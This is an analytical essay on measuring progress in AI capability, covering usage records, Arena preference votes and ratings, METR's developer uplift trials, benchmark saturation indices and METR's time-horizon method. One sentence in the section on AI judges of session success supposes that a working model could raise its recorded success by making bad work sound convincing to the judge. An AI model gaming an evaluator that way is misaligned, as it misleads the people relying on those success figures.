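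A verified success rate of 30% may be closer to its ceiling than it looks, because some successes leave no hard evidence. A user who gets a working script may close the window without a word, for example, and a better model won't necessarily change that. In the extended IRT formula, d, the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model, could therefore be far below 1.

METR has tried comparing models from before and after a release. Anthropic gave it results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations in April and May 2026, a period chosen to include the release of a new model. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI with the time the task actually took. Anthropic reported in August that the early results indicated a significant speedup from newer models over older ones. METR had also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an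 earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

Limiting the comparison to a short period around a release leaves less time for the user base to change, but users still choose which model to use. If they reserve their largest tasks for the new model, and larger tasks offer larger time savings, some of the apparent speedup comes from that choice.

### What never reaches the records

People mostly ask AI to do what they expect it can do. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the finding that scientists used Claude most where AI already performed well, and not on the problems they ranked as hardest. A biologist who saw a model fail at an analysis in March has no particular reason to try it again in June, so if the June model could do it, the usage records would not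 show the improvement.

Some people never try the tool. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* describes a similar gap in computer and mathematical work, where language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use of Claude reached 33%. Usage records can't show how well a model would have done on the remaining tasks.

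Even when people attempt something ambitious, the developer may see only fragments of it. Many businesses build their own agents and send requests to Claude through an API, a connection between their software and Anthropic's. Anthropic has no reliable way to join these requests into sessions, so a project that an agent works on all night may look like thousands of small, unrelated actions. Anthropic therefore studied 998,481 individual uses of tools, such as running a command or sending a message, and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Its study of 400,000 coding sessions covered only interactive use, which avoided this problem but left out a substantial share of activity, including work that runs with no person present.

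A model also judges which sessions succeeded. It sees only the transcript, so it cannot tell whether the user kept the code or whether the code still worked a month later. The recorded success rate could rise because the model doing the work gets better at making bad work sound convincing, or fall because a stronger judge finds more mistakes. Researchers comparing two periods should at least use the same judge for both and check a sample of its judgments against independent tests.

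Privacy rules remove some of the most informative cases. When a new ability first appears, perhaps five people are using it, and a tool that drops small groups will leave out their conversations. According to the pilot's appendix, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, because outside testers linked one group to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum protects privacy better, but researchers will see rare uses later. Simple tallies are less affected because they don't depend on finding a group of similar conversations.

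Usage records also miss abilities that the public cannot use. When Anthropic published *Claude accelerates protein design*, it was blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model, so public records from that model could not show how good it was at biology. Unreleased models leave no public records. In 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had made a large advance on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Before the announcement, only the company's own records could have shown this.

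### Signals that survive

The longest and hardest sessions are still worth tracking. Percentiles of session length shift whenever casual users arrive or leave, so a better measure is the number of long sessions per thousand established users. A session may also run long because the model is stuck. When Anthropic examined why people interrupted Claude, 17% of the reasons were that it was slow, hanging or doing too much. An analyst should therefore count only long sessions whose results pass an independent check, and measure length by work done rather than time elapsed.

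Tasks that an older model failed are even more informative. Take the invented firm from the start, with 995 easy requests and 5 hard ones in every thousand, and suppose that every attempt is independent. An analyst collects the requests that the old model failed and gives them to both models again:

| Requests attempted | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 98.9% | 99.7% |
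| Those the old model had failed once | 60% | 79% |
| Those the old model had failed twice | 6% | 50% |

The difference between the models grows from less than one percentage point to 44. Requests that fail once are mostly easy ones that the old model got wrong by chance, so it gets 60% of them right on another attempt. Crediting the new model with all 79% would therefore be a mistake. After two failures, nearly all the remaining requests are hard.

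This also works fairly well despite the noise that spoils ordinary success rates. If 2% of the easy requests fail whatever the model does, as in the earlier example, those requests make up most of the ones that failed twice, and the success rates drop to about 1% for the old model and 9% for the new one. A few hundred requests are still enough to show this ninefold difference clearly.

Rerunning users' original failed requests would be more reliable than waiting for users to retry them, because those who come back may be unusually hopeful or may have rewritten the request. Rerunning requires the users' consent and, for coding tasks, a copy of their files from the time of the request. A developer could start with its own staff's requests.

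A fixed panel of expert users would avoid most of the problems that newcomers cause. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) calculated time savings separately for each person on each day, the kind of record a panel needs.

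Panel members also improve with practice, and Anthropic's staff are under pressure to use Claude heavily. To separate the effect of practice from that of a better model, researchers could delay the upgrade for a random half of the panel. They should also look at the hardest task each member finishes, since something other than the model may limit total output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic employees' Claude sessions waiting for a human. A much more capable model might not raise the output of someone who already can't keep up with their agents.

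Developers could set up such panels now. For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions while protecting their privacy. Outside researchers in the pilot could not follow anyone over time, because each study drew a separate random sample from a single period. They also received no data from business customers, whose work probably includes many of the hardest tasks. To use these signals, an overseer would have to recruit its own panel or persuade developers to run one and share the results.

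## What users notice and what controlled trials add

Where nobody runs such a panel, people judge a new model by their own impressions and the news. Both can miss a large gain. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and Lovely pointed out in TIME that many mainstream news sites had still not mentioned it weeks later. The Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Yet o3 had scored about 72% on a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, where the best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. This example is better evidence about journalists than about users, because OpenAI had announced o3 without releasing it, so only a small circle of people could have tried it on a hard problem.

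Many users were unimpressed by GPT-5 when it was released in August 2025. Two weeks later, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while. GPT-5 seemed slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Newport's explanation was that training bigger models on more text had stopped producing large gains, so companies were refining existing models for particular kinds of task, which raised benchmark scores more than usefulness.

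AI kept improving, at least at software. METR's time horizon estimate more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and by early 2026 METR considered its enlarged set of test tasks nearly saturated. In mid-January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the whole year, and within two months those about software engineering already looked much too conservative. Newport remained sceptical in a 2026 podcast episode, *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, questioning what METR's chart measures and denying that there had been a general surge in AI intelligence. METR tests mostly software tasks, so its chart can't settle that broader dispute, but it is enough to answer the question of August 2025.

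### Who is in a position to notice

In *Is AI Progress Stalling?*, the economist Arnold Kling reported using AI for nothing that he couldn't have done with it two years earlier. He had read that AI was much better at mathematics, "but I don't have math problems to solve", and he had no pressing software project either. A lawyer replied that AI brought a "game changer" every six months. The latest was a business account that let ChatGPT read files from Google Drive, a product change that could have happened without any change to the model. Both reports may be accurate, but neither helps much in estimating how far the models had advanced.

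Axios, in *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, reported in July 2026 that only a "tiny slice" of Americans could judge OpenAI's Sol against Anthropic's Fable on a coding benchmark. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but only a little over 50 million of them paid, and only a fraction of those ran coding agents. Access was also limited, because Sol began as a preview for selected organisations and US export controls took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June. A lack of user excitement during those weeks would not have been evidence about Fable's capabilities.

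### Measuring progress by what people ask for

If most people's requests are easy, one option is to measure progress on those. The economist Tyler Cowen proposed doing this the way economists measure living standards in *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, a July 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Researchers would list what people use AI for, such as legal advice, homework, travel plans and recipes, and track how well models do on that list. They would weight each use by the time people spend on it or, better, by what people would pay for it.

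Cowen predicted that, measured this way, progress since late 2022 would look even greater than other tests suggest, because everyday answers had become much more reliable. He expected future progress to look slow by the same measure, because many answers were already so good that they could hardly improve.

The choice of weights can change the result completely. Suppose the invented firm from the start would pay $1 for each easy request that a model gets right and $500 for each hard one:

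| Basket | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 995 easy and 5 hard requests, counted equally | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| The same requests, weighted by willingness to pay | 32% | 64% |
| 900 easy and 100 hard requests, counted equally | 89.9% | 95.0% |

Weighting the same requests by willingness to pay makes the gain obvious. The last row shows what might happen if the staff discover what the new model can do and start giving it harder work. The gain between the same two models is five percentage points with the later basket, compared with less than one with the earlier basket. Economists have the same difficulty when people's shopping changes, as Cowen acknowledged.

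A basket is a good measure of value to present users, and probably the right one for a firm deciding whether to pay for an upgrade. It misses gains on tasks that nobody asks for yet, because those tasks have a weight of zero. Cowen suggested estimating what people will use AI for in five years and tracking progress on that, but this would require guessing which abilities will matter.

Everyday answers may also be further from perfect than they look. In 2026 Arena, a company that collects users' votes on AI answers, used search agents to check more than two million factual claims that models had made in real conversations. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Answers about law and government were the least accurate, although Cowen had used legal advice as an example of something that could barely improve. A model that made fewer such errors would be more valuable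 to users, but they might not notice, since few people check each claim.

### How votes become ratings

Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, comes close to testing models on a consumption basket of real requests, because its users bring their own. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote.

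A statistical formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 50 means a 57% chance of winning. The formula has the same shape as basic IRT, with a rival model in place of the task's difficulty. As in IRT, only differences matter.

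One clear advantage of voting over a test with an answer key is that users can keep preferring better answers after every model has passed the test, as Peter Gostev (2026) pointed out in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data. But when both answers to an easy question are correct, voters have to choose on some other basis, such as clearer layout, and those votes count as much as a vote for the only correct proof.

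### Easy prompts, hard prompts and style

Arena's prompts range from "hello" to server configuration. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used a language model to check more than a million of them against seven criteria, such as complexity and domain knowledge. They then ranked models separately on the roughly 20% of prompts that met at least six. Llama-3-8B, a small model, had matched an early version of GPT-4 in the general English ranking but fell well behind it on these hard prompts.

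The site later added a stricter "expert" category, which contains about 5.5% of prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* compared the rankings using equal numbers of votes, since small samples spread scores out by chance. The scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones. This is a modest improvement, which raises the top model's chance of beating the thirtieth from 58% on all prompts to 62% on expert ones.

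For some pairs of models the difference is much larger. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* adjusted data from December 2025 for style and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a general rating of 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 a general rating of 1465, so voters were almost equally likely to prefer either. On expert prompts, Opus was rated 1545 and Grok 1440, which gives Opus a 65% chance of winning. This example is extreme, because Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any of the other 138 models.

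Style affects the votes too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They added differences in formatting, length and language to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate their effects while holding the models' identities constant. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning (about 18 points on the rating scale), and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8% better odds (about 14 points). In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, though that may be partly because better models write more.

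Adjusting for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether such adjustments make rankings reflect capability better by comparing them with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Strong models may write clearer, fuller answers, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect of quality along with the effect of style. To separate the two, researchers would need to change an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed.

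Votes follow capability to some extent. Across the ten models in *RSI Arena*, progress on benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with human ratings. But a model that reasons for longer and then gives a short answer may do better on a benchmark and worse in the votes, because voters see only the short answer. Accuracy is also only weakly related to preference. When Arena gave factual accuracy more weight in its ratings, most of the top models lost points.

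### What a tie proves

Between 30% and 40% of votes in three sets of Arena data were ties. The usual rating systems treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* and found little support for it. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they tied, apart from a slight drop in ties for the most unequal tenth of pairings. Ignoring ties when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by 1–3%.

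A single tie is therefore very weak evidence of equality. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that two models are as far apart as that most unequal tenth. A tie is about 0.9 times as likely if they are that far apart as if they aren't, so it should lower the estimate to roughly 28%. A tie does show that one person had no clear preference between two answers to one request. If the request was hard and both answers pass an independent check, the tie also raises the lower bound on both models' ability, but it doesn't show which could do more.

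Nearly equal ratings over thousands of votes are stronger evidence, but only about the prompts people submitted. The December ratings for Opus and Grok illustrate this limitation.

A tie can mean that both answers were good or that both were useless. Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad, and the share of these votes gives an absolute measure of satisfaction, which ratings do not. Gostev reported that in battles between the top 25 models, this share fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 9% in the latest period. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. These figures may understate the improvement, since users have probably made harder requests and come to expect more over time. Experts also still judged both answers bad often enough that they could notice considerable further improvement.

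### Whether AI makes people faster

A vote records which answer someone liked, but not whether it helped with their work. Uplift studies test this by comparing people's performance with and without AI. METR ran an influential one in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025).

Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and usually recorded their screens.

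Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

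In the recordings, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found working with AI less tiring, which might explain why it felt faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

The trial is weak evidence of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do in general. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using the same model could often write the core of a solution on their own but left out tests and documentation. A model can therefore have a substantial ability and still slow an expert down, because finishing its work can take longer than starting from scratch.

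METR's trial casts serious doubt on self-reported gains. In METR's survey of early 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Their estimates of the value gain rose from 1.3 times for March 2025, given in retrospect, to 2 times for March 2026. The trial was under way in March 2025 and was finding a slowdown, though it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. The rise in estimates might be informative even if both figures are too high, as long as people exaggerated by about the same amount each time, but nobody has shown that they did.

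### Why the trial became harder to run

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero.

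METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

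Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take five hours by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and two longer tasks that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10% instead of 50%. A better model could even reduce the measured saving, if developers refused to do more of their tasks by hand and withheld those too.

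The time measurements had also become less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

It is unclear how much the result understates the true speedup. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), made deliberately generous assumptions about the missing developers and tasks and estimated a speedup of only about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents the new data as suggesting "material acceleration". That is plausible given what developers told METR, but the measurements alone don't establish it.

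### Trials and the pace of releases

Six months passed between the start of the second study and METR's update, long enough for developers to release several stronger models. Participants could use the latest tools, so the result averages over a changing set of models and can't show which release made a difference.

The trials are also too imprecise to detect most jumps. The new developers' results had a standard error of about six percentage points. The results of two trials of that precision, one on an old model and one on its successor, would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to reach two standard errors. Greater precision requires more tasks, and METR expects trials to become more expensive as the work that people must do without AI takes longer.

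Blind votes are much quicker. About 45 decisive votes between two models would reveal a gap on expert prompts as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Because one prompt in 18 is tagged as expert and a third of votes end in ties, getting those 45 takes about 1,200 votes in all. Even this was too slow for Arena, which in July 2026 began publishing automatic scores for new models while votes came in.

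A trial that compared two models directly could be faster. Researchers would randomly assign each task to the old model or the new one, without telling the software developers which they were using. Nobody would have to work without AI, so developers would have less reason to hold back their best tasks. With the same precision, the trial could detect a difference of 12 points. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which would suit this design. The tasks would have to include some that the old model usually fails. To produce a result in time to affect the new model's release, the trial would have to start before then, so only the company that made the model or an evaluator with early access could run it.

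## Benchmark saturation and the search for harder tasks

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, produces results much sooner than a trial. METR needs at least a week or two to test a new model on its tasks, while its studies of developers take many months. The tasks can also be far harder than anything most users ask for, so a benchmark can reveal gains that usage records and votes miss. However, models soon solve most of the tasks, and the benchmark then reveals little about further gains.

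When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. If all the problems were equally hard, the rise in score would equal about 6.6 units of ability under basic IRT, more than twice the gap between the old and new models at the invented firm. A second rise in ability of the same size could add at most 2.4 percentage points to the score.

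### When a test stops telling models apart

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score it allows in practice. People often use the term more loosely, for any benchmark with high scores. If the top models cannot be reliably distinguished but are not close to the practical maximum, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when developers find a better way to build models.

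If a test's grading is faulty, scores can stop rising even while models keep improving. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

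SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

SE is the standard error of the gap, or how much the gap might vary by chance with the choice of questions. R is the gap divided by SE. When the top five models are too close to separate, R is near 0 and S is near 1.

The unusual part is m. Normally it would be the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 97% and the fifth best 95% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions:

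| Value of m | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 27.7 points | 0.07 | 0.99 | very high |
| 31.6 (square root) | 4.9 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1,000 (full size) | 0.9 points | 2.29 | 0.005 | very low |

The two-point gap passes the usual test for a real difference when the full sample size is used, but the same benchmark counts as highly saturated when the square root of the sample size is used instead. Under the square-root formula, a benchmark of this size stays in the "high" category until the gap exceeds about 3.4 ordinary standard errors. Some reduction in the sample size is reasonable, because leaderboards often combine results from different test set-ups, which adds errors that the ordinary formula leaves out. But nothing in the data shows that the square root is the right reduction.

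When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full size, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, though most of the others moved only to a neighbouring category. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

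The index also does little to distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all score between 20% and 21% on 1,000 questions would get an index of 0.99, even though four fifths of the test would still be unsolved.

### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which developers had used repeatedly in their own reports. Twenty-nine had an index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Saturation was somewhat more common among old benchmarks (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those released within the past two years), but the trend was not statistically significant. The rate among recent benchmarks suggests that writing new tests may not be enough to solve the problem.

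Expert authorship seemed to help more against saturation than any other design feature. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and several, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after long exposure. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference. Multilingual tests looked more resistant to saturation, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

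Keeping the test questions secret did not appear to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, though this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Researchers would have to follow individual benchmarks from their release to find out whether size makes a benchmark last longer.

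Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly with new or harder questions. METR's refresh of its time horizon suite shows how much this can help and how it affects comparisons with earlier results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which expresses AI performance by how long tasks take humans. Unlike a percentage score, which cannot rise above 100, a time horizon has no maximum, though measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks.

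The first step is to time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Because these people have never seen the project before, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who knew the code might need much less.

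The model then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon (the human time at which its chance of success is one half), and β is a slope that sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

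For example, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of roughly 12 hours and a slope of roughly 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. It predicts at least 80% success only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent randomness in the curve comes from differences among the tasks, so running the same tasks more often does little to make the estimate more precise.

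### Why the interval widens at the top

In late January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end of the 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Three weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

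This spread comes from how METR calculates the interval. It repeatedly draws a random set of tasks from the suite, leaving some out and counting others more than once, and fits the curve again each time. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, as Cotra noted, so only a few tasks showed where it failed. When a draw leaves out most of those few, the curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% at a length far beyond any task in the suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours. When a draw includes extra failures, the many successes on shorter tasks still keep the estimate from falling very far.

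The shallow slope makes gains even harder to detect. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on 46% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon on 56%. If all 31 long tasks took 16 hours, the standard error of the success rate would be about 9 points, so a doubling of the horizon would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Results on very easy tasks can also distort the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better than the real one, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

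A handful of tasks can considerably change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and excluding those tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from four machine learning research tasks on which it had done far better than Opus 4.5. Training on the public tasks might produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at machine learning research.

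The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates, so the longest horizons are probably too long. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

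On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. The suite could still provide a lower bound for such a model, but it could no longer show whether the next model was slightly better or several times better.

### The new tasks of November 2026

In their update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with an average of every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

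These figures are hard to reconcile with the February estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon grows 5.7-fold in nine months, so 12 hours would become nearly 70. Either the February estimate was too high, as several of METR's own checks suggested it might be, or the new tasks are harder for models than older tasks that take humans just as long, or both.

They also change how the forecasts of early 2026 look. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised this to a guess of over 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, which had seemed too conservative, but it isn't a clean test of either forecast because the tasks changed.

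METR also included tasks that require judgement and that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

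One likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. Models are nonetheless improving at such work. On the evaluation design tasks, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". A borderline design may meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would want to use.

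Ratings like these are much coarser than a time horizon. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A large gain in judgement could therefore be harder to spot than an equally large gain in coding, even for an evaluator looking for it.

### Growth rates and absolute lengths

Outside analysts have tested how far METR's numbers depend on its methods. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in late November after allowing for uncertainty in human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

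The doubling time should be more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon is also twice as long. A rise from 3 hours to 12 becomes a rise from 6 to 24, which is still two doublings.

ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only the successful times, which underestimates the length of tasks that many people gave up on. This error lowers the horizons, while the overestimates at the top of the suite raise them, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

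Even with the reanalysis, the trend is still vulnerable to a change of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a far bigger shift than any ErnestScribbler found. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the old ones. Each update to a benchmark slightly weakens the link to earlier results, and eventually the old models are no longer available to test.

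*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Under that curve, each additional task a model solves multiplies its horizon, and METR mostly measures models that it expects to advance the frontier. This explains why a little progress looks like a large jump in hours, and it is a good reason not to treat every doubling as the same gain in capability. But the horizon rises only when models solve more tasks, so the trend would have flattened if developers had stopped improving them in 2024.

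The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption was roughly right elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have reflected this flat stretch, and each doubling beyond 30 minutes required more improvement.

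There may also be a limit to how long a single task can be. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra suspects that a team could similarly divide most software projects lasting many months into pieces of a few weeks each. If so, a model that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with other copies of the model dividing up the work. Its time horizon would then be a poor guide to the largest project it could finish. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a project so cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

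### Horizons on real work

Some critics think the chart greatly exaggerates what models can do outside a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

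Naam derived those longer horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR did not measure them itself, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap is still credible. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI also reports that its models perform worse on tasks that employees assign than on METR's original suite.

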